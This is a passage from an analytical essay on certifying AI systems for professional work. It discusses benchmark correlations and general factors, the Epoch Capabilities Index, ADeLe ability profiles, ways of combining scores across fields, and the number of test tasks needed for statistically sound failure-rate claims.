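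If *g* is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with *g*. A vocabulary test that correlates with *g* at 0.8 and an arithmetic test that correlates with it at 0.7 would then correlate with each other at 0.56. Ten varied tests give a good estimate of *g*, because the peculiarities of each test largely cancel out, and that estimate helps to predict the score on an eleventh. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the model behind many current intelligence tests. The model has *g* at the top, ten broad abilities such as quantitative reasoning below it, and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom.

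A general factor need not have a single cause. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern of correlations would appear if people had many small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on a large random sample of them. Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlapped.

Correlations compare candidates with one another and don't show whether any of them is good enough. Suppose ten systems score between 80 and 98 per cent on a law exam, then finish in the same order on a pensions exam with scores between 30 and 48. The rank correlation is perfect, but every system fails pensions. The certification body could use these results to predict an eleventh system's pensions score from its law score. Without them, it could not tell from the law score that pensions were so much harder. A general factor could therefore help predict a model's performance in a field where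 other models have been tested, but hardly at all in a field where none have.

### Whether models have a general factor

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to the number of abilities. A long list of things a model can do is therefore no evidence of a general factor. To look for one, researchers treat models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests.

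Models' scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and concluded that benchmarks are more closely related than current reporting assumes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar in size.

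Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in its data, where results on one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A buyer usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other, and the correlations among those are probably lower. The current leading models already rank differently on different benchmarks of professional work.

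Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one analysis that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), another that found one, and Epoch AI's, which found two. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models and to overly narrow sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI's second factor was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers to carry out tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

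### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses these correlations to give each model a single number on an index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to its *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* compares this number to an IQ score because it is meant to measure a broad ability that is useful in many tasks. Many models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI links the benchmarks through models tested on several, much as an examiner could compare two schools' exams using pupils who sat both.

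The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all three from the benchmark scores and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The two benchmarks in this table have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

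| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at index 140 | At 145 | At 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 48% | 72% |

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. At that level the formula predicts about 91 per cent on WeirdML and almost 100 per cent on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI can no longer distinguish between the leading models.

Once a model has at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent, Epoch AI can estimate the model's index and use it to predict a score on any benchmark in the set, which is close to the kind of prediction that a certification body needs. The index is also related to a measure outside its formula. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research group, which is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. The median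 correlation between the index and its benchmarks was 0.90, but Epoch AI notes that a high correlation is unsurprising because each benchmark feeds into the index. For the worst-fitting benchmark, the correlation was only 0.46.

A highly specialised model may get a low score on the index despite being very capable in its own field, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A certification body that used the index to screen applicants could therefore turn away a model that reads chest scans superbly and does nothing else. The index can also mislead a buyer who assumes that a high score covers every field. Of the twelve benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's general component, most test science, mathematics, programming or puzzle-solving, and none tests law or medicine. OpenAI has abandoned one of them, SWE-bench Verified, because of contamination and faulty tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains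 that the general index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate index for that field.

The indices for single fields don't solve the problem. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with 160 overall. But Epoch AI scales the field indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show whether AI as a whole is lagging in a field. Difficulty is also relative to other models, as Epoch AI points out, and not to people. A model with 160 for accounting would do better on accounting benchmarks than most models, but an accountant might still reject its work.

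### One ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but models improve at all of them together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for work on each ability. This is a version of the dispute between Spearman and Thomson, except that the contingent explanation also depends on how developers spend their money.

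A certificate covering untested fields would be far easier to defend in the deep world. In the contingent world, a model is good at pension law only if its developer put effort into pension law or something very close to it. Predictions from other fields would then be most likely to be too optimistic in fields too small to interest a developer. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though such training could also improve other skills.

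Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that hasn't leaked and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. Outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model, but the simulated dispensary in an invented country would be a reasonable candidate.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, offers a simpler explanation for the large factor. Bigger models do better at nearly everything, and factor analysis, which psychologists designed for people, does not account for model size. The dominant factor therefore appears to mostly reflect the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), just as it would mostly reflect age among the children with the big shoes. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce the benchmark scores, with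 some measurement error. On data from the same leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues used, this removed the dominant factor and fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis did. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size.

Size can still be a useful predictor, since a much larger model will usually beat a much smaller one in a new field. But it doesn't help choose between two models of similar size, and a certifying body that treated the factor as a measure of professional judgement would be certifying models for their size.

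Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue for dropping the idea of an underlying intelligence. They compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and with their scores on tasks such as extracting names from text. A model that beat another on the puzzles often did not beat it on the other measures. They conclude that evaluators should measure generality directly, as average performance over a range of tasks.

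In Dhar and colleagues' thought experiment, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot on all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that no such quantity can meet the sports' conflicting demands. But the result is built into the experiment, which stipulates that the sports conflict and has only the successful engineer train a robot on polo. A certification body faced with an untested field is in the position of the engineer who trained a robot only on handball and badminton. Dhar and colleagues also prove that learning from *n* tasks tightens the guarantee for further tasks by a factor of about √*n*, but only if those tasks come from the same distribution. Test results in law and medicine are therefore evidence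 of competence in structural engineering only if the body has some reason to think all three belong to one population of tasks.

They are more convincing when they argue that two systems with the same average should not be treated as equivalent if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones. To capture this difference, they measure how widely a system's successes spread across levels of difficulty and define generality as 1 divided by the spread. Used alone, this number would favour weak systems. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a spread of 0.29 and a generality of about 3.5. One that solves every task up to difficulty 2 has a spread of 0.82 and a generality of about 1.2, although it can do everything the first can and more. The certifying body would therefore have to look at the whole curve of success against difficulty.

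### Ability profiles

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) produces such curves with a method called annotated demand levels (ADeLe). The method estimates how much each question demands of several abilities and how much of each demand a model can handle. The estimates for a model make up its ability profile.

They began by writing 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each rubric describes levels from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more, and gives three example questions per level. A puzzle about which categories overlap might be at level 4 for logical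 reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people's minds.

They then took 16,108 questions, which they call instances, from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, and had GPT-4o assign each a level on every rubric, almost 290,000 judgements in all. To check these, five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's levels correlated with the agreed levels at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the rubric.

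Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions, the strongest being OpenAI's o1. To measure each ability, they kept only the questions that demanded no other ability at a higher level, so that this ability was likely to decide the result. For Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science, this left about 3,800 questions. The model's success rate fell as the questions demanded more of this knowledge, and Zhou and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the results. They took its ability to be the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, which was 4.3.

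A model's ability should change little with the mix of questions. Llama answered 62 per cent of the 3,800 questions correctly. If a tester added 500 copies of every level-5 question, that average would drop below 40 per cent, but Llama's success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same. Unlike a position on the Epoch index, an ability also doesn't change when somebody releases a new model.

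A profile can predict a result and explain it. If a model's four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's corresponding demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For finer predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, which estimates the probability of success from the question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

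They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one it got wrong. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The table compares the method with two predictors that use the question's text. One is a version of Llama fine-tuned for the purpose, and the other uses numerical representations of the words. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

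| Questions | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From benchmarks and tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictor ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong about three times in four. This is the best result of the three methods, but it is probably not good enough to decide which patients' questions a system may answer. The proportion was 0.71 for o1 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figure for o1 to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 got 84 per cent of the whole set right and left the predictor few failures to learn from. The shortage must be worse for the models of late 2026.

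The journal version appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method is about 88 per cent accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and that it can forecast success on unfamiliar tasks. The preprint reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on benchmarks the predictor had trained on, and 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's figure is therefore probably an AUROC on familiar benchmarks rather than the percentage of correct predictions on new tasks.

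A certification body would care at least as much about whether the predicted probabilities are right on average. They were off by about one percentage point on familiar material and four on new benchmarks. If the predictor gives a 95 per cent chance of success and the true rate is 91 per cent, the system fails 9 per cent of the time instead of 5, almost twice as often as the certificate implies.

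The rubrics also limit how well the method can predict performance in particular professions. One of the five knowledge rubrics covers medicine, law, education, business, agriculture and most of engineering together. A question about drug doses and a question about wills can get identical levels on all 18 rubrics, and the predictor will then give the model the same chance of answering each correctly, even if the model is much better at medicine than at law. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add rubrics, and a certification body would need at least one for each profession. The "new" benchmarks were sets of written questions like the old ones, so the results don't show how well the method would predict performance in a day's work with clients.

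### How far 50 per cent is from a professional standard

A model with an ability of 4 fails half the level 4 questions that depend most on that ability. A pharmacist who dispensed half of the difficult prescriptions wrongly would lose their licence. The 50 per cent point, a convention from psychological testing, is a sensible way to compare models because it's where the curve is steepest and easiest to estimate, but it isn't a pass mark.

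The same curve can show where a model meets a stricter standard than 50 per cent success. Suppose a model has an ability of 4.3 and its chance of success at demand level d is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(4.3 − d))), where the slope of 1.5 is invented. Its success rate reaches 95 per cent only at level 2.3 and below, and 99 per cent at about level 1.2. With a slope half as steep, it would reach 95 per cent only on tasks below level 0.4, although its ability would still be 4.3. Zhou and colleagues found that the slopes do vary. For example, the curves for knowledge of social science were much flatter than those for attention. A certificate should therefore state the highest level at which the system meets the profession's standard, with the 50 per cent point as background at most. Testers would need many easy questions to find that level, because it depends on rare failures on easy tasks.

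### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

Under the definition in Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model must display significant generality and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The article doesn't specify how to test this. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that models should count as meeting the description if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale (learning from raw data without human labels).

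The models that Zhou and colleagues tested included OpenAI's old Babbage-002, which has 1.3 billion parameters. It would presumably qualify under the recital, yet it answered only 10 per cent of the questions correctly. A definition this broad makes sense for the Act, which uses it to decide which developers have legal duties, but it means that a developer can't present its model's legal status as evidence of competence.

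Burden and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, to turn the phrase into something that evaluators could measure. The Commission has not adopted their views. They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and choose four:

- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

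The domains on this list are mental abilities rather than fields of work. The list leaves out professional knowledge and metacognition. Metacognition includes knowing when one doesn't know, which a profession would hardly do without.

An evaluator first chooses the model and tools to test, excluding any model that can't follow instructions for varied tasks. The evaluator then runs the model on the ADeLe questions and estimates its ability in each of the four domains, again at the 50 per cent point. Burden and colleagues want to tie these levels to human performance, so that a level 3 question, for instance, would be one that one person in 1,000 can answer. An average human score would be much less informative. Suppose a model scores 37.5 per cent on two tests where people average 50. If everyone scored exactly 50 on the first test, the model did worse than every person, but if people's scores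 on the second were spread evenly from 0 to 100, it beat more than a third of them.

Human norms become impractical at high difficulty levels, since testers would need around 100,000 people to find one who can answer a level-5 question. Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting people who are likely to know the answer. For a professional certificate, the choice of people matters even more. Britain and the United States have roughly three doctors for every 1,000 people, so a question that only one person in 1,000 can answer might be fairly ordinary for a doctor. The norm would have to come from practitioners, and even their answers are only a guide to what patients need. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the study, has since argued, as lead author of an article in *Science*, against judging AI by whether it reaches human level. Europa Press' *El futuro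 de la IA* reports that the article proposes cognitive profiles instead.

### Combining the scores

Finally, the evaluator has to combine the scores for four abilities into one decision. Burden and colleagues tried three kinds of average on the 15 models and found that the choice made little difference, because most models scored fairly evenly across the abilities. OpenAI's o1 scored between 5.19 and 5.33 on all three averages. The threshold mattered more. They suggest that 4.0 matches most people's idea of a general-purpose model and give GPT-4o as an example, but in their table GPT-4o scores 3.90 and a distilled DeepSeek model with only 14 billion parameters scores 4.13. They also discuss requiring a pass in three of the four domains.

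Uneven profiles are the main concern for a certificate. Suppose a system scores 0.9 in medicine, law and accounting and 0.3 in engineering. The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root. The harmonic mean divides four by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, which penalizes low scores more heavily. The last column shows the lowest engineering score that would still meet an overall pass mark of 0.7, with the other scores at 0.9.

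| Rule | Combined score | Lowest engineering score that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A certification body should judge a system by its lowest score, or more exactly require it to reach each field's own pass mark, because a client who needs a bridge checked is not helped by the system's skill at accounting. With any kind of mean, a developer can also make up for a weak field by improving a strong one. If the three scores of 0.9 rose to 1.0, the harmonic mean would rise from 0.60 to 0.63 with engineering as bad as before. Adding fields makes this worse. With nine fields at 0.9, a system could score zero in the tenth and still have an arithmetic mean of 0.81. Even if the pass mark were a harmonic mean of 0.7, the system could pass with about 0.23 in the tenth.

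The EU can reasonably be more lenient in classing models as general-purpose than a certifier can be in judging their competence. If the EU wrongly classes a model as general-purpose, the developer has some extra paperwork, and a model with one blind spot may still be in wide use. If a certifier wrongly judges a model competent in engineering, someone may build a bridge from its faulty design.

Within one field, a test can reasonably let strong scores make up for some weak ones, since a good doctor can be weaker in dermatology than in cardiology. Minimum scores for each part of the test, as in Korea's medical licensing exam, limit how much weakness can be offset, and they should be highest for the topics where mistakes do the most harm.

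The minimum rule can fail competent systems, because scores are partly luck and each extra field is another chance to fail. Suppose a system is good enough in every field and each field's test would correctly pass it 95 per cent of the time. If the results are independent, it has an 81 per cent chance of passing four fields and only a 60 per cent chance of passing ten. Averaging the scores would hide the failures. The certifying body can instead issue a certificate that names the fields the system passed, and let the developer submit a new version for the others. The system that scored 0.3 in engineering could then be certified in medicine, law and accounting, provided that its 0.9 is good enough in each.

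## How many tasks a certificate would need

If a system has to reach the pass mark in every field on its certificate, the certification body needs enough tasks in each field to find out whether it does. Suppose the standard is a failure rate below 1 per cent, and a system passes 100 tasks without a mistake. This does not establish that the system meets the standard, because one that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time would have a 37 per cent chance of doing the same.

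### The zero-failure bound

The 37 per cent is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times. In general, a system with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The body wants *n* to be large enough that a system with a failure rate of 1 per cent would get a clean sheet no more than 5 per cent of the time. So it solves

0.99^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

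and sets 299 tasks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same number for tests of whether models produce harmful output.

When *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. A system that passes *n* tasks without a failure therefore has a failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that haven't appeared yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 note in the *BMJ*, reminded surgeons who claimed to have had no deaths from keyhole surgery that a complication can be absent from a series of operations and still happen later.

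The 95 per cent describes the test, not the probability that this system is good enough, which also depends on what the body knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that statisticians should use such knowledge openly in these calculations. For example, 299 clean tasks should be less convincing for a system whose earlier versions all failed about 2 per cent of the time than for one whose earlier versions hardly ever failed. But most of what anyone knows about earlier versions comes from the developer, so a cautious body might use it only as a reason to ask for more tasks.

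Lowering the failure limit tenfold takes ten times as many tasks. A limit of one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the safety levels that various industries demand. A general industrial standard, IEC 61508, sets its top level for rarely used equipment at about one failure in 10,000 uses, which would take 30,000 failure-free tasks. Aviation's top level is about one failure in a billion hours, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testing alone would need three billion failure-free runs to support a one-in-a-billion claim. Engineers partly avoid this much testing by adding backups and people who can step in. If a reviewer caught nine in ten of a system's errors, a system that failed 1 per cent of the time would let through one bad result in 1,000. The certifying body would then need evidence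 about the reviewer too.

### Ten fields, and some failures

With 299 tasks in each of ten fields, a system that fails 1 per cent of the time in every field has a 5 per cent chance of passing all the tasks in any given field. Its chance of being wrongly certified in at least one field is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, the body can limit the risk in each field to 0.5 per cent. Then *n* = ln 0.005 / ln 0.99, so each field needs 528 tasks, for a total of nearly 5,300. If an expert took an hour to mark each one, marking would take one person about three years. With 100 fields, each would need 757 tasks, for a total of almost 76,000.

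If the body certified all ten fields or none, it could go back to 299 tasks per field, because a system that was substandard in one field would have to pass that field's test by luck to be certified. But a system that failed one task in 1,000 would then have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through all ten tests without a failure.

Existing tests have far fewer tasks than a certificate would need. The graded part of GDPval, OpenAI's set of real work assignments, has 220 tasks for 44 occupations, or five each. A system that did all five tasks for an occupation perfectly could still have a failure rate of up to 45 per cent in that occupation, at 95 per cent confidence.

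Requiring zero failures would also reject many good systems within a single field. A system that fails 0.5 per cent of the time has half the failure rate the standard allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure. The certifying body can allow some failures if it sets more tasks. The following numbers of tasks, rounded to the nearest ten, would still be enough to show a failure rate below 1 per cent.

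| Failures allowed | Tasks, one field | Tasks per field, ten fields | Chance that a system failing 0.5% of the time passes in one field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 530 | 22% |
| 1 | 470 | 740 | 32% |
| 2 | 630 | 920 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 1,410 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,690 | 2,130 | 77% |

The confidence and reliability percentages in these claims are easy to mix up. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army guide for statisticians, says that 29 tests without a failure are enough for 90 per cent confidence in 95 per cent reliability. But a system that was only 95 per cent reliable would pass 29 tests in a row 23 per cent of the time, which is too often for 90 per cent confidence. The 29 tests support 95 per cent confidence in 90 per cent reliability. Having 90 per cent confidence in 95 per cent reliability takes 45 tests, which is also the figure in *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying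 AI systems that control machines.

The closer a system's failure rate is to the limit, the more tasks the body needs to tell whether it is above or below. *CORE-RL* therefore suggests starting with a small test and adding tasks only while a pass still looks possible. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for AI agents, allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. In its example, an agent needs a pass rate of 85 per cent, but after 50 trials the range of plausible rates extends down to 78.9 per cent, so the result is inconclusive. A body that extends its test has to fix the rules in advance. If it checked the figures after every batch and stopped as soon as they looked good, a weak system would have many chances to pass by luck. Some statistical bounds stay valid however often the results are checked, and according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* they need only a small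 multiple of the usual number of tests.

### What the tasks are a sample of

All of these numbers assume that the body draws its tasks at random from a defined population. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how the mix of tasks can otherwise distort the result. A system that sorts photos of pets gets 95 per cent of cats right and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 per cent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the right figure for German pets is 90.7 per cent. If the seller had promised 90 per cent accuracy on German pets, the second tester would have wrongly failed the system.

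No one can sample the whole population of requests that a general-purpose model may receive. No list of them exists, and many of next year's will be about laws, drugs and companies that don't exist yet. It also isn't clear what counts as one task, since "help me start a business" could count as one or forty. Certification would itself change the mix of requests, because people who heard that a system was certified in medicine would presumably ask it more medical questions, and harder ones.

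The nearest substitute is a developer's log of past requests. A random sample from the log would support a claim about the average request in it. But a model could fail less than 1 per cent of requests overall and still fail every request in a field that makes up less than 1 per cent of the log. If one request in 10,000 is about pension law, a random sample of 300 has a 97 per cent chance of containing none.

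The body can list the uses it will certify and define a population of tasks for each, as in the held-out accountancy test built from a year of job logs. Wiesbrock does this for automatic trains, whose operational design domain (the conditions they are designed to work in) can include how often different weather, signals and track occur. A certificate might then state that the system fails on fewer than 1 per cent of year-end accounts for small companies, when the accounts are mixed in the proportions found at 30 named firms in 2026. It would not cover uses missing from the list.

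The accountancy test also included extra cases of rare but dangerous kinds, so the 3/*n* rule applies to each kind separately. If 30 of the 300 cases are companies close to insolvency and the system gets all 30 right, the body can conclude only that the system fails on fewer than about 10 per cent of such companies.

### Why a few long cases won't do

A body that lacks the resources for 300 tasks may not be able to substitute five long, realistic ones. Examiners who tested doctors this way found that performance on one case is a poor guide to performance on the next, which they call case specificity.

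In Australia and New Zealand, intensive care trainees must each examine two real patients, with a different pair of examiners for each patient. Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, analysed 296 attempts and found a correlation of only 0.30 between a candidate's two scores. Scores from the two examiners watching the same patient correlated at 0.91, but the examiners had discussed the candidate before settling their marks.

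The problem seems to persist among experienced doctors. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) put 18 qualified anaesthetists in charge of two simulated emergencies each, and the correlation between their performances was about 0.2. The sample was a small group of volunteers, but the figure is typical. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports that correlations between cases rarely exceed 0.1 to 0.3.

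Researchers disagree about the cause. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) found that about 80 per cent of the error in one set of scores came from differences between questions about the same case, and very little from the cases themselves. A Korean study, *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, found the same pattern. Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical competence*, concluded that doctors' performance depends on a general problem-solving ability as well as on which cases they know. Examiners who accept Norman and colleagues' explanation would ask more questions about each patient, and those who accept Hoffman and colleagues' would use more patients, but neither group would rely on a handful of observations.

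### Dividing up the variation

Hoffman and colleagues used generalisability theory, a method that divides the variation in scores among its sources, such as candidates, tasks, raters and occasions. Candidates' ability accounted for 25 per cent of the variation, cases for 63.4 per cent, and examiners and other error for the remaining 11.7 per cent. The examination is reliable to the extent that differences in scores reflect differences in ability:

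reliability = 25 / (25 + 63.4 / cases + 11.7 / (cases × examiners))

With two cases and two examiners per case, this is 0.42. The usual minimum for an important medical exam is 0.8. Doubling the number of examiners would raise the figure only to 0.43, because the 63.4 is divided by the number of cases, which would still be two. Doubling the number of cases would raise it to 0.59, and using 11 cases would raise it to 0.8.

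Evaluators can do the same calculation for AI systems, with repeated runs as the occasions. The balance between sources of variation can be quite different when AI models do the marking. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that AI judges gave to several dozen systems. The judges disagreed about which systems were better, and adding tasks does not reduce that disagreement. With one judge, reliability on a chat benchmark called MT-Bench therefore could not exceed about 0.8, however many tasks were added. That ceiling is for judges built on current models, and it fell to 0.6 when Anand included weaker and older judges. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines*, the April 2026 study of automated marking, the choice of judge was also usually the largest source of variation.

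Anand's ceiling almost disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. A certification body can't use this method, because it needs an absolute verdict rather than a ranking.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a more general method in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It separates a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate for the wider population is more uncertain because it also reflects which questions the benchmark's makers happened to pick. In the paper's analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. A certificate needs the accuracy on the wider population, which again raises the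 problem of defining that population, because most benchmark questions were not drawn at random from one.

Their statistical model also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report* gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent: solving word problems about small tables of data, and judging whether arguments were logically valid. Models mostly got a given table problem right every time or wrong every time, but were more likely to get a given logic problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

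### Same score, different failures

Suppose a tester runs two systems five times each on the same 100 tasks, and both score 90 per cent. System R fails each attempt at random with a probability of 10 per cent. System F always fails the same ten tasks.

| Successes in five attempts | System R: number of tasks | System F: number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 90 |
| 4 | 33 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
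| 0 | 0 | 10 |

Systems R and F both score 90 per cent on a single run. When each task is attempted five times, system R succeeds every time on 59 per cent of the tasks (0.9^5 = 0.59), and system F does so on 90 per cent.

If 100 small firms ran the same payroll every month with system R, each would have a 28 per cent chance of a year without mistakes, so about 72 would have at least one bad month. With system F, 90 firms would never have a problem and ten would have the same problem every month.

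A certifier has to know whether a system fails on a fixed set of tasks or at random, because the remedies differ. For system F, it can look for what the ten failed tasks have in common. If they all involve staff who changed their hours mid-month, it can leave those payrolls out of the certificate. Running system F again and comparing its answers doesn't help. System R has no such group of tasks to leave out, but repetition helps. If the office runs each payroll three times and takes the answer that comes up at least twice, the success rate rises to about 97 per cent. Researchers at Princeton University, in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), regard failures on a fixed set of tasks as easier to manage, because developers can target them. That's true if somebody finds the pattern. Random failures are easier to manage when a second run is easy to do and the answers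 are simple to compare, as with a payroll, but harder when an action can't be undone, such as sending the payment.

Real agents are somewhere in between. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, from the same Princeton group, ran 15 models five times on each of 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general assistant tasks. They scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the outcome is always the same and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Over many runs, system F would score 1 and system R 0.64.

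Every model tested had low consistency, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models find more ways to do a task. Across two years of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability did. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later and may be more consistent, but a certification body couldn't assume that from their higher scores. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for companies that deploy agents, sets a stricter standard for safety, requiring an agent to follow its safety rules in every one of several repeated trials.

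Whether failures are random or fixed also affects how many tasks the body has to write. It might try to save money by running 30 tasks ten times each, for 300 runs. If the system's failures are completely random, those runs are as informative as 300 separate tasks. If the failures are fixed, the other nine runs of each task add nothing, and 30 tasks without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. If half the variation is between tasks and half between runs, the 300 runs estimate the average about as precisely as 55 separate tasks run once. Repeated runs help show what kind of failures a system has, but they can't replace new tasks.

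### The best of many attempts

A developer could truthfully report any of three success rates for system R: 90 per cent of attempts, 59 per cent of tasks if all five attempts must succeed, or 99.999 per cent of tasks if at least one of five must. The last rate is meaningful only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt, as a computer can with a mathematical proof. For system F, all three rates are 90 per cent.

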